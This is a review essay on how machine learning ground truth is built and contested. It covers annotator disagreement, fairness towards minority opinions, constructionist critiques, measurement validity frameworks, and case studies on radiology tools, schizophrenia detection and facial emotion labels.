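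Later versions tried to separate the three causes of disagreement. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) stresses that unclear sentences and ambiguous labels make even good annotators disagree, so a fair measure of annotator quality has to account for both. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) measures the quality of annotators, items and labels, with each measure depending on the other two. This is meant to avoid mistaking careless annotation for ambiguity, or the reverse.

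### Annotators who read the task differently

Developers can look for like-minded annotators by using a computer to cluster them according to patterns in their answers, as Kairam and Heer (2016) did in *Parting Crowds*. The annotators had marked entities, such as people and places, in Wikipedia articles and tweets. In both collections, the clusters' answers differed systematically from the experts' labels, which did not fall within any single cluster.

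*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) reports that the clusters differed partly in how strictly people read the category definitions. A strict reader might mark only "Angela Merkel" as a person, while a looser reader would also mark "the chancellor". Both readings are reasonable. But if a different group labels each text, the majority vote can follow the strict reading in one text and the loose reading in the next, so a model is trained on labels that don't consistently match any annotator's rule.

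This finding partly supports the people who want better guidelines. Marking entities is not a matter of taste, so a developer who discovers the two readings can choose one and write it into the guidelines. Clustering is also limited evidence, because a computer can sort people into clusters even if their answers differ at random. Someone still has to read the answers and decide whether a cluster reflects a valid interpretation or a shared misunderstanding.

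Schaekermann and colleagues put annotators into groups of three with one dissenter, had them discuss the item in writing, and then let each person keep their label, change it or call the case "irresolvable". The tasks were spotting sarcasm and identifying relations between terms, the second of which had an objective answer. Whether a group could settle a case depended on how much its members had disagreed at the start and why, and on how much and how well they discussed it. A developer therefore can't tell from a six-to-four split alone whether discussion would help.

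### Unfairness towards opinions

By 2019 researchers were asking how losing annotators' disagreement affected the people who use a system. Balayn, Szlávik and Bozzon (2019) wrote *Unfairness towards subjective opinions in Machine Learning* for a workshop on human-centred machine learning at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. Research on fairness had mostly looked at discrimination against protected groups, such as biased predictions of who will reoffend. Balayn and colleagues called a system unfair if it works better for users with some opinions than for users with others.

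Researchers used a dataset in which ten annotators judged the toxicity of each comment. The annotators disagreed on 61% of the comments, and they split evenly on one about Israeli policies. Two of ten annotators called a polite request for figures about the ozone hole toxic, which might be an unusual opinion or a mistake.

Other researchers had usually removed such disagreement by taking a majority vote or discarding the most disputed comments, as *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) describes. Binns and colleagues had trained separate models on men's and women's labels in 2017, but people also disagreed within each group. Even with a soft label, such as 60% toxic, a platform can't tell which of its users would object.

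Balayn and colleagues therefore proposed that a model should predict a label for each pair of comment and user. The platform could then hide a comment from a child and show it to an adult. To measure how unequally a model treats people, they suggested three steps:

1. Work out how often each annotator differs from the majority vote, and group people with similar rates.
2. Work out how often the model matches each person's own labels, and average this within each group.
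3. Take the standard deviation of the group averages as the unfairness score, and their mean as the model's general performance.

Researchers compared a model trained on majority votes with one trained on individual labels and each annotator's age, gender and education. Both had a general performance of 0.68, so an ordinary test would have rated them equal. The unfairness score was 0.07 for the first model and 0.04 for the second. With two groups, for example, accuracies of 75% and 61% would give 0.07, while 72% and 64% would give 0.04. The first model did worst for the people who disagreed most with the majority. The second did better for them, but still not as well as for others.

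The comparison shows that two models with the same score can serve people differently. However, it used only one dataset and simple models, and the researchers gave no margin of error for a difference of 0.03. The groups are also a problem, because some of the people who often differ from the majority click at random, and no model can predict random clicks. Balayn and colleagues would first filter out the worst annotators with a tool such as CrowdTruth, but they noted that existing filters could not distinguish bad labels from unpopular opinions. Showing people some of the same comments twice, as Sen and colleagues did with pairs of concepts, would have helped to tell them apart.

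Personal labels also cannot settle every decision. They suit a filter that each reader controls, but a platform that deletes a comment deletes it for everyone. Balayn and colleagues worried that ignoring minority opinions strengthens filter bubbles, in which people see only views like their own. Yet a filter that shows each person only what they already find acceptable could also strengthen those bubbles. It would also need personal information about users, and the researchers accepted that users would lose some privacy.

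### What happened to the critique

These proposals are useful only if researchers know who labelled a dataset, and they often had little information about the labellers. The makers of WordSim353, for instance, did not say which communities its annotators came from. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2019) examined whether machine learning papers in social computing report where their human labels come from at all.

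Researchers who study users still do much of this work. More than half of the papers reviewed in *The Consensus Trap*, which covers 2020 to 2025, came from CHI and its sister conference on cooperative work. Only about 5% came from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, although the review filtered NeurIPS papers more strictly. *The Consensus Trap* found that developers still commonly treat disagreement as noise. More and more annotators check labels suggested by a model, and they tend to accept any that look plausible, so some who would have disagreed never give their own answer.

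## The view that ground truth is made by people and institutions

Critics such as Sen and Aroyo asked whose answers a gold standard records. Scholars in science and technology studies, a field that observes how scientists and engineers work, start with the decisions made before anyone labels a comment. Somebody has already decided that toxicity is the problem to solve, how many categories to use, which comments to collect and whose judgement will count. On this view, those decisions make the ground truth, and other decisions would have made a different one. Högberg and colleagues therefore write of "a ground truth" and "ground truths".

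*Ground Truth Tracings (GTT)* (Kang, 2023) reaches a similar position. Kang interviewed people who build machine listening systems, which evaluate recordings of voices, to find out how far they deal with the complexity of the human voice. Kang describes making ground truth as "a form of intentional biasing", because it fixes in advance the range of answers a system can give.

### How one laboratory built a ground truth

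*We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) is a first-hand account of a team making these decisions. From November 2013, Jaton spent two years in a European computer science laboratory and joined three researchers working on saliency detection, which means finding the parts of a picture that catch the eye. Software can use this to crop or compress photographs. People differ about what catches their eye, and in 1998 the makers of the first saliency algorithm for ordinary photographs admitted they had no objective reference to test it against.

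In 2007 Liu and colleagues made the problem testable by narrowing it. They collected about 130,000 photographs and kept the 20,840 that they judged to contain a single salient object. Three people drew a rectangle around the object in each picture, and the researchers kept the roughly 13,000 pictures on which the rectangles overlapped by at least 80%. Nine more people labelled 5,000 of these, and the average of their rectangles became the correct answer. The labels agreed closely, but the researchers had twice thrown out the pictures most likely to cause disagreement. Other laboratories adopted the dataset and competed for years to find the one conspicuous object in each picture.

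Jaton's team wanted an algorithm for more typical photographs, with several objects and faces. The existing ground truths contained few of these, so the team built its own from 800 pictures, 632 of which showed faces. They discussed leaving out well-known basketball players, because people pay more attention to a face they recognise. Thirty crowdworkers drew rectangles around whatever attracted their attention, for about $950 in total, and the team then spent a week tracing exact outlines by hand. One researcher called the choice of object "a really fuzzy decision" but thought hardly anyone would argue about where a tree ends.

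The new algorithm beat the published ones on the new ground truth, but a major conference rejected the paper. All three reviewers wanted to see tests on existing datasets. According to Jaton, the algorithm would have lost those tests to the published ones, which were designed for pictures with one object in the middle. A year later the team sent the same algorithm and dataset to a smaller conference, presented the dataset as the main contribution and won a prize for the best short paper.

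The case is good evidence for Jaton's conclusion that an algorithm learns to reproduce whatever its ground truth defines as the target. But he goes too far in concluding that algorithms from different ground truths are "not commensurable". The reviewers had a good reason for their request, since a team that tests algorithms on its own dataset can easily get the best result. Researchers could train both kinds of algorithm on both datasets and report every result. This would help someone who needs to crop family photographs choose an algorithm, even if no single one came out best.

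### Who decides what a label means

In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, Muller, Wolf and colleagues (2021) studied teams that relied on subject experts for labelling. They found three patterns, which they call principled, iterative and improvisational design. As the names suggest, teams differ in how much they settle before labelling starts and how much they work out as they go. The meanings of labels were "malleable, changeable, and negotiable depending on who is applying them", a phrase that Högberg and colleagues quote.

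Hired annotators often have less room to negotiate, and may have nobody to tell if they think a category makes no sense. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli and colleagues spent several weeks at two annotation companies and interviewed 24 people, including annotators, managers and computer vision practitioners. They describe how clients impose their own categories on annotators, who have to apply them regardless of what they see in an image. In *Whose Truth?* (2022), Miceli adds that outsourcing firms keep these workers apart from the rest of the production chain, in precarious jobs and under constant surveillance.

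*The Consensus Trap* looked for such problems across a much larger literature. The review started with 30,897 papers from seven conferences, narrowed them to 3,043 by keyword and then to 489 by title and abstract, and kept 346 after a reading of the full texts. It reports that some workers, especially in poorer countries, fear they won't be paid and so guess what the client wants instead of giving their own views. Payment per item also rewards quick, generic answers. One of the studies it cites estimates an "invisible tax" of 33% for the unpaid time crowdworkers spend looking for tasks and dealing with the platform.

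This is a problem for the statistical methods as well as the workers. If all ten annotators guess that the client wants strict labels, they will agree that the comment about voters is toxic, and neither a majority vote nor Dawid and Skene's model can show that they were guessing, even with more annotators under the same contract.

The review also found that 252 of the 346 papers (72.8%) focused on rich Western countries and only 35 (10.1%) on the Global South. Equipment may be part of the reason, since about 60% of potential annotators in emerging economies have only a smartphone, while most annotation tools need a desktop computer. In South Asia, some women do annotation work in secret because their families would object.

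Several of these figures come from single studies. The geographical count describes where research was focused, which may differ from where annotators live. The review left out journals and regional conferences, which probably raised the Western share. The review shows that workers sometimes label to please the client, but it doesn't estimate how many labels this changes.

### Experts' conclusions without their practice

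Annotators with high status and secure jobs can also produce misleading labels. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in 2019 observing the radiology department of a large US hospital while its managers evaluated five AI tools. The developers reported high scores, mostly on AUC, where 1 means that a tool ranks every ill patient above every healthy one and 0.5 is no better than chance. For brain tumours, they used a similar measure of how well the tool's outlines matched the experts'. When the hospital tried the tools on its own cases, the results were disappointing for all five.

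| Tool | Reported score | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's bone age | 0.99 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | One of four experts, then a specialist's approval | One specialist |
| Chest x-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 0.93 | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist |
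| Breast cancer, ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist |

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing "know-what", the conclusion an expert reaches, from "know-how", the practice that leads to it. A label records only the conclusion. In the clinic, radiologists compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and the profession regards failing to do so as malpractice. But the radiologists who read mammograms for the developers' study had not seen the earlier images, because the developers wanted a like-for-like comparison with the tool. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and ignored the rest of the patient's clinical information.

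This explanation is plausible, but the table complicates it. The two breast cancer tools had the best-founded labels, since a biopsy can show whether cells are cancerous, but the hospital judged the tools mainly by one radiologist's opinion. Some of their apparent mistakes may have been the radiologist's. One manager said the mammogram tool was wrong in many cases and the radiologist was wrong in many others. Different patients or scanners could also have lowered the results.

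So the study gives good evidence that the managers couldn't judge the tools properly with the labels they had, but weaker evidence that the missing know-how caused the poor results. A tool that reliably predicted biopsy results in new patients would be useful even if it worked nothing like a radiologist.

The managers went ahead with three of the tools. For the trial of the chest tool, they had changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal". They knew that an enlarged heart is a medical finding, but they wanted to use the tool to decide which patients a doctor should see first, and the change affected how many cases moved up the queue.

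### Four construction sites and two maps of Mars

Högberg and colleagues argue that every kind of label involves such choices, and they describe four "construction sites" where people make ground truths. The first is direct measurement with instruments. The second is expert interpretation, as when neurologists spent hours painting regions onto brain scans. The third is labelling by a crowd. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries confirmed whether a picture showed a given thing. The fourth is synthetic data, such as lung scans to which researchers have added artificial nodules. The researchers know exactly where those nodules are, but only because they decided what a nodule should look like and where to put it.

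Because each ground truth depends on such choices, Högberg and colleagues say that a model has only "situated reliability", meaning that it is reliable in a particular setting and its score may not carry over to another. They cite research on public MRI scans that undocumented processing had made easier to work with than raw ones. A model's performance fell by 47% when researchers applied it to newly collected scans. The effects of these choices can also last for decades. In the 1990s, the makers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shrank its images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers were slow. People still have to shrink new images to use them with the thousands of classifiers trained on it.

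Högberg and colleagues' main practical proposal is to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare how a model does on each. Their example is a project that classified the surface of Mars. A model that sorted the terrain into 14 types was right 74% of the time. The researchers then grouped the same pixels into five broader classes and trained a new model, which was right 92% of the time. Högberg and colleagues say nobody can tell which ground truth is "right" without knowing its purpose, such as choosing a landing site for a rover.

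Much of the improvement probably came from the grouping itself, because confusing two kinds of sand no longer counts as a mistake once both belong to one class. The higher score therefore doesn't make the second map better. If the broad class "sand" includes both firm sand and soft sand in which a rover would sink, mission planners need the map with 14 types, despite its lower accuracy. If they only need to avoid boulders, the extra types may be a distraction.

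### What "it could have been otherwise" shows

All these cases support the claim that people chose the question, the categories, the examples and the annotators, and that other choices would have produced other labels. That is true of every dataset, including one that records which fields contain wheat. A stronger claim is that nothing beyond those choices makes a label right or wrong. Högberg and colleagues blur the two claims when they call every ground truth "a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth", since a thermometer is also a human construction and can still give the wrong temperature.

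One of their own examples counts against the bolder claim. Researchers who catalogued new craters on Mars counted a crater as "fresh" only if they had pictures from before and after it appeared. Högberg and colleagues point out that some genuinely fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because no earlier picture existed. But those labels can be wrong only if there is a fact about when each crater formed. The two maps of Mars don't contradict each other either, just as the same crop can be correctly labelled both "wheat" and "cereal".

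Alternative ground truths can exist without being equally good. In a magazine essay, *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, Jaton calls ground-truth datasets "limited and arbitrary". "Limited" is fair, but "arbitrary" fits less well, because his fieldwork shows people making choices for reasons that others can assess, such as avoiding famous faces. Jaton's earlier article accepts that people can compare ground truths by their methods, statistical rigour and usefulness. *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism* (Jaton, 2021) also argues that the biases in a ground truth are not bad in themselves, since a model needs some outside reference to learn from.

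The bolder claim is much more plausible for contested constructs such as toxicity, where there is no biopsy or crater to check.

Even so, some toxicity labels are worse than others, for example those from annotators who did not read the comments. The critics rely on such standards themselves. *The Consensus Trap* objects to workers guessing what a client wants, which makes sense only if their honest judgements would make better labels. Constructionists explain well how a label came about, but to say which labels are better, they need an account of what the labels are supposed to capture. Researchers who treat labelling as measurement start with such an account.

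### Objections and replies

Högberg and colleagues respond to several objections, with mixed success. One objection is that a dataset is simply the best available record of natural facts. They reply that other decisions would have led to a different ground truth. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because one of several possible records can still be the most accurate.

Others treat an expert, or a crowd, as a sensor that neutrally registers what is there. Critics reply that even experts are inconsistent. That rules out an infallible expert, but not Dawid and Skene's approach, which allows for errors, because inconsistent judgments can still carry information about the right answer. The objection is stronger when there may be no right answer independent of people's judgments, as with toxicity.

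Their argument is stronger against the suggestion that more data would solve the problem. More frequent pictures of Mars would let researchers date more craters. A thousand annotators would show more precisely how opinion divides on the comment about voters, but no number of labels can settle whether contempt for voters should count as toxic.

The last objection is that all this is too much work. Högberg and colleagues answer that the work is necessary, and that developers should weigh the effort against the consequences of overestimating a model. They don't estimate either, so their answer is hard to judge in general. Some alternatives take much less work than others. Merging 14 terrain types into five probably took little new labelling, whereas Jaton's team needed about four months to build its dataset from scratch.

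There is also evidence that a second ground truth can be worth having. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet in 2019 and found that changing only how they sampled the pictures could change models' accuracy by a large amount. A developer who tested on only one set would not have known this.

### Writing the decisions down

The easiest remedy is to record the choices. In 2021 Gebru and colleagues published *Datasheets for Datasets*, a list of questions about why and how people made a dataset and what it is suitable for. Högberg and colleagues would add questions about which other choices were possible, how they might have changed the results and what conditions a new setting must meet. Zajac (2022), who observed people designing a ground truth, explains that the recording has to happen early because choices made before the labelling often become invisible, and nobody can then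 inspect them when something goes wrong.

The hospital's experience shows that buyers need to know what a tool's annotators saw and how they reached their answers, as well as who they were. Managers who assessed the bone age tool were frustrated that they could not find out who had labelled its x-rays. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) therefore advises managers to look into a tool's ground truth before they adopt it. However, the chest tool's developers had reported that their four radiologists had between four and 28 years of experience, and the tool still disappointed. A list of credentials would also not have told anyone that the mammogram readers worked without earlier images.

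Many teams don't record this. *The Consensus Trap* found that documentation often leaves out annotators' disagreements and small decisions, such as how to crop an image. For the comment about voters, a good record would state who wrote the guidelines, whether annotators could lose pay for an unusual answer, and that they split six to four. If the platform published the record, someone whose comment had been deleted could see whether to challenge the rule or the way annotators had applied it.

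Documentation can't restore information that the makers of a dataset threw away, such as which mushrooms were of unknown edibility. It also doesn't stop people from using a ground truth they know is faulty. In *Groundwork for AI*, Jaton (2023) studied a consortium that built a benchmark for personalised cancer treatment. The benchmark was meant to test predictions of which tumour fragments the immune system will recognise. Researchers disputed its accuracy but, as Högberg and colleagues note, kept using it because the task had no other working benchmark.

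## The view that contested concepts can still be measured

Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring things that nobody can observe directly and that people define differently, such as ideology and democracy. Because they have no correct answers to check their results against, they define the concept, choose a way to measure it, and test whether the measurements behave as they should if they capture that definition. Some researchers want developers to treat labels for concepts such as toxicity the same way.

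Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the approach to computer scientists by starting with height. Each reading from a ruler is the true height plus an error:

reading = true height + error

If errors in measuring height are random, the average gets closer to the true height as readings are added. But on dating websites men overstate their height more often than women do, and by more. Averaging more profiles doesn't remove this bias, just as a majority vote doesn't fix mistakes that annotators share.

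Other constructs, such as a patient's need for care, are harder to measure because they can't be observed directly. Some US health programmes offer extra help to the patients who need it most, and find them with software that predicts each patient's future costs and treats high cost as high need. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with similar needs, and only 18% of the patients one such model picked were Black. A model could predict costs perfectly and still be a poor measure of need. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms blamed on unfair algorithms come from mismatches like this between a construct and its operationalisation.

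### Reliability and seven kinds of validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A statistical model scored him at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. Toxicity labels can be checked for reliability by showing annotators some comments twice, as Sen and colleagues did with pairs of concepts.

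Reliable labels can still be consistently wrong, so researchers also assess construct validity, the degree to which the labels capture what they claim to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven kinds. The toxicity examples here are hypothetical:

| Kind of validity | Question | How toxicity labels could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Mild swearing scores higher than death threats |
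| Content | Does the procedure cover the construct, and only the construct? | The guidelines mention slurs but forget threats |
| Convergent | Do the results match other measures already shown to be valid? | They don't match a well-tested survey of the people insulted |
| Discriminant | Do the results differ enough from measures of other things? | They follow swearing so closely that friends joking count as toxic |
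| Predictive | Do the results predict related things that the procedure left out? | Readers are no likelier to leave after a "toxic" comment |
| Hypothesis | Do the results support what researchers already know about the construct? | Toxic comments are a known cause of complaints, but "toxic" comments draw no more than others |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | The platform deletes posts by people describing abuse they received |

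Content validity also covers how the parts add up. If a score simply counts insults, five mild ones outrank a single death threat.

Jacobs and Wallach admit that the line between predictive and hypothesis validity is blurry, and they treat validity as a matter of degree. They also warn that a convergent check can be falsely reassuring. A new toxicity classifier may match an old one only because both learned from labels that track swearing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this framework to judge models, the language models that developers use to rate other models' output.

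### Toxicity at four levels

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe the steps from a vague idea to a number. They adapt a framework that Adcock and Collier published in 2001, and their own example is text that demeans social groups. For toxicity, the four levels might look like this:

1. **Background concept.** This is everything people mean by "toxic", including threats, slurs, swearing, contempt and perhaps relentless sarcasm.
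2. **Systematised concept.** The platform writes an explicit definition and ties it to things people can observe. Suppose it defines toxicity as attacks on people and lists three signs: a threat or wish of harm, an insult aimed at someone in the discussion, and a comparison of a group to animals or a disease. A comment's score is the number of signs it contains.
3. **Measurement instrument.** This is the operationalisation. It includes the annotators, their training, guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and the rule for combining their answers.
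4. **Measurements.** These are the scores that actual comments receive.

The score for the earlier comment, "People who vote for this deserve what they get," depends mainly on whether it expresses a wish for the voters to be harmed or only a prediction that a policy will hurt them. Annotators may still split six to four, but they now disagree about something specific, and clearer examples in the guidelines might help. Someone who thinks contempt for voters is toxic even without a wish for harm disagrees with the definition instead. Wallach and colleagues call the first kind of dispute operational and the second conceptual. The two look the same in a dataset that uses only the label "toxic".

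They think machine learning researchers often jump from the first level to the third. Crowdworkers were given general definitions of a stereotype for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and may have decided differently from one another.

Developers sometimes reply that they already check their measurements against labelled data. Wallach and colleagues consider this a very narrow test, because the labels may not have been validated either.

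### When rival definitions are both reasonable

People are likely to disagree most at the second level, and the philosopher W. B. Gallie tried to explain in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) why some of these disagreements never end. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, where one team relies on fast bowling and another on accurate bowling. There are no points or judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. All the teams took up the game by imitating the same players, but each team admired different things about those players. Each team's supporters can therefore give good reasons for calling their own side the champions, and no general rule decides between them.

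Gallie thought that art, democracy, social justice and a Christian life work similarly. Democracy can mean mainly that a majority can remove the government, that every citizen has an equal chance to reach office, or that citizens continuously take part in politics. Two people who agree on all the facts about a country can still disagree about how democratic it is, because they rank these features differently.

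Toxicity doesn't quite meet Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept, because he required the concept to credit people with some valued achievement, and "toxic" names a fault. Civil discussion, which toxic comments spoil, would fit better. Toxicity does fit the looser definition used by Jacobs and Wallach, who apply the term to any construct with several meanings that depend on context and sometimes conflict.

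Toxicity labels can be valid only for a stated definition of toxicity, so two datasets that define it differently can contradict each other and both be valid. Jacobs and Wallach require only that researchers say which meaning they are measuring. Some social scientists want everyone to agree on one meaning before measuring, which Jacobs and Wallach find impractical.

Jacobs and Wallach's main example is a dispute over COMPAS, software that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. Journalists showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The software's maker replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that such a system cannot meet both standards when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides were measuring different ideas of fairness,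 and that choosing between them is a question of values that the mathematics had obscured.

Some definitions of a contested concept can still be better than others. Gallie argued that people can recognise the strength of evidence that doesn't persuade them, and that a wavering supporter can have good reasons to change sides. He also accepted that some long disputes are confusions in which people use one word for two things. A developer should check for that first. If some annotators use "toxic" for comments that drive readers away and others use it for comments that are morally wrong, the platform can ask two questions and collect both labels.

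### What annotation teams can check besides agreement

Harvey and colleagues apply these ideas to the daily work of labelling. They want teams to find out why a label went wrong before they try to fix it, and they distinguish five sources of trouble:

| Source | What went wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator didn't follow the instructions | Retrain or remove annotators |
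| Ambiguity | The instructions don't settle the case | Rewrite the instructions |
| Impossibility | The item contains too little information | Add context or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on personal values or beliefs | Rewrite the instructions or change the categories |
| Identity | The wrong kind of annotator answered, such as a language model in a survey of human preferences | Remove those annotators |

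Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated all low agreement as error, rejected many annotators' work and didn't pay them. Widespread disagreement is more likely to mean the instructions or the items are unclear.

They recommend giving annotators a "cannot be labelled" option, which helps to separate poor items from poor instructions. They also recommend asking people to label some items twice, which is rare. Only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research report how consistent annotators were with themselves. Harvey and colleagues suggest that repeated labels can help to distinguish ambiguity from subjectivity. This seems doubtful, because an annotator who reads a vague instruction in one way will probably read it the same way next month, just as someone with firm values will give the same answer. Repeated labels are better at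 exposing carelessness. Statistical models such as the one by Chew and colleagues are designed to separate more of these causes.

Teams can test validity too. One interviewee had people who knew the relevant theory rate how clear each proposed label was and how well it matched the theory. Other researchers could predict which annotator had written an example in some widely used language tests. That is a failure of discriminant validity, since the examples reflected the writers' habits as well as the skill they were supposed to test.

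Convergent checks are often impossible because nobody wrote the definition down. In a review of datasets about negation in language, a third had no annotation guidelines, and the rest had incomplete or inconsistent ones. Nearly all the interviewees informally looked through some labels to see whether they seemed right, but they didn't publish the results. Harvey and colleagues want teams to record these checks so that later users can learn from them.

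These proposals are sensible, but the evidence for them is still indirect. Harvey and colleagues did not compare teams that follow their advice with teams that don't, so nobody knows how much the advice would improve the labels or whether the improvement would justify the extra work.

### Schizophrenia on social media

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, ran a test of this kind on labels for schizophrenia. Researchers who wanted to detect the illness from people's posts rarely had access to diagnoses, so they used stand-ins. Ernala and colleagues rebuilt three of these from Twitter:

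- **Following:** 861 people who followed the account of a schizophrenia support organisation.
- **Self-report:** 412 people who had written that they had a diagnosis.
- **Checked self-report:** 153 people whose statements two psychiatrists judged genuine after reading up to 20 posts around them.

For each group, the researchers found similar Twitter users who had given no such sign and trained a model to tell the two apart. They trained a fourth model on patients with a clinical diagnosis and healthy volunteers. Then they tested all four on 20 other patients and nine other healthy volunteers.

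| Labels used in training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on the clinical test | Patients identified (of 20) | Healthy people wrongly flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 89% | 21% | 2 | 5 |
| Self-report | 72% | 48% | 12 | 7 |
| Checked self-report | 80% | 55% | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 72% | 76% | 14 | 1 |

The model that scored highest on its own data performed worst on the patients. Labelling everyone ill would have been correct for 20 of the 29 people (69%), more than with any of the three stand-ins.

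The "following" model relied on words such as "mental health", "illness" and "stigma". Carers, clinicians and charities also follow a support organisation, and they use those words, but the patients mostly didn't. One patient wrote largely about travel and hobbies, and the model trained on checked self-reports classed that person as healthy.

The psychiatrists' labels show that agreement between annotators does not guarantee an accurate model. Their kappa was 0.81 when they sorted genuine statements from doubtful ones, yet the model trained on their labels flagged eight of the nine healthy people. The psychiatrists may still have judged the statements correctly. People who announce a diagnosis in public can have schizophrenia and still write differently from patients who keep it private, so the choice of people in the dataset may be as much of a problem as the labels.

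The size of the drop is uncertain. The test included only 29 people, so each person moves the accuracy by more than three percentage points. The stand-ins came from Twitter, while 99% of the posts in the clinical data came from Facebook, so the fourth model had the advantage of training and testing on much the same kind of writing. The researchers compared the language on the two sites and got similarity scores of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy volunteers. But they also got 0.98 when they compared the self-reports with the patients' posts, and the self-report model still failed, so a high score is weak evidence that the change of site didn't matter.

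The study still gives good reason to distrust a model tested only on the same kind of label it learned from. In a 2024 review of the field, Owen and colleagues wrote that the next decade "may see" reliable methods for predicting mental health from social media.

Ernala and colleagues could run their test because psychiatry has a better measure to compare with, based on structured interviews and agreed criteria. *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning* points out that a yes-or-no diagnosis is still a simplification, because it leaves out relapse, recovery and the states in between. Toxicity has no comparable measure, so researchers studying it have to rely more on the other kinds of validity.

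### Emotion in faces

Datasets of faces often carry labels such as "angry" or "sad", which can easily be mistaken for records of what the person felt. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, separate three questions that researchers have mixed up: what people's faces do when they feel something, how accurately other people read those feelings, and how people respond to the look of a face regardless of what the person feels. Annotators who see only a photograph can tell a developer how the face looks to them, but even if ten of them agree that a woman looks sad, she may only be tired.

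Whether the labels also measure feelings depends on how closely facial expressions match feelings. In a 2019 review of the research, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that people scowl when angry or smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a great deal between people, situations and cultures, and the same expression can accompany different emotions.

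*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* describes a study of photographs in which actors posed in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. Raters also judged the emotions in the photographs differently depending on whether they knew the scenario. Actors are not ordinary people having real feelings, though, and Dawel and colleagues object to research that relies on posed faces.

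*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a larger study of spontaneous reactions, found a closer link between expressions and feelings. People in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 emotional videos and reported what they felt. Viewers' expressions were a very accurate predictor of the average feeling a video produced. Facial movements had largely the same meaning across cultures, but individuals varied widely.

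These findings are compatible, because individual differences can cancel out in an average. A film studio might use labels on a few hundred faces to learn which scene frightens an audience. An employer who used the same labels to judge whether one job applicant was nervous would have much weaker grounds. The labels could be valid for the first purpose but not the second, which is why Wallach and colleagues want researchers to test validity again whenever they use a measure in a new setting.

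Even a test that looks sensible can mislead if it uses the wrong target. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which people labelled videos of faces for emotion from moment to moment. The researchers judged the labels by whether a model trained on them could predict something much broader, such as whether a person was generally sad.

### Who writes the definition

People can still disagree about toxicity after it has been clearly defined. The platform that chose the three signs also decided that contempt for voters is acceptable if nobody wishes them harm. Other people can reasonably reject that decision, and no validity test can show that they are wrong about what "toxic" should mean.

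A team can also raise agreement by leaving out something that matters, as the team that labelled trial transcripts did. If the platform lists only signs that are easy to spot, for example, it may miss the sarcasm that drives people away. Validity tests can catch such mistakes, but teams choose which tests to run and when to stop. Wallach and colleagues concede that there is no definitive answer to how valid a measurement must be, although they want stronger evidence when more is at stake.

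They respond to the worry about who decides by arguing that a written definition at least lets other people see the decision and dispute it. Few users can judge a classifier's code, but anyone can read a list of three signs and say what is missing. In their own work in industry, their list of ways in which text demeans people had left out calling disabled people "inspirational", and the omission came up when they consulted members of the groups concerned.

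This is a good answer to the charge that measurement hides value judgements. It is less help to people whom the platform hears and then ignores. Measurement can't settle whether they should have a say, because that is a question about authority.

Evidence can still count against a definition once the platform says what the definition is for. If the aim is to keep people in the discussion and they keep leaving threads that score zero, the three signs leave something out. If the aim is to uphold a standard of decency, those departures are only weak evidence against the definition, because people also leave polite discussions that bore them.

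## The view that disagreement belongs in the data

Even when a platform defines toxicity clearly, its ten annotators may split six to four on the comment about voters. Perspectivists want the dataset to record that split, and many of them also train and test models on the separate labels. Their simplest argument is that merging labels is irreversible. Anyone with the ten labels can compute a majority vote, or weight the annotators as Dawid and Skene did, but nobody can recover the ten labels from the single label "toxic".

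### Human label variation

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that two people can't both be right. For example, if someone asks a friend whether everything is OK and he answers that he is just mad at his agent, one annotator may reasonably read this as a yes and another as a no.

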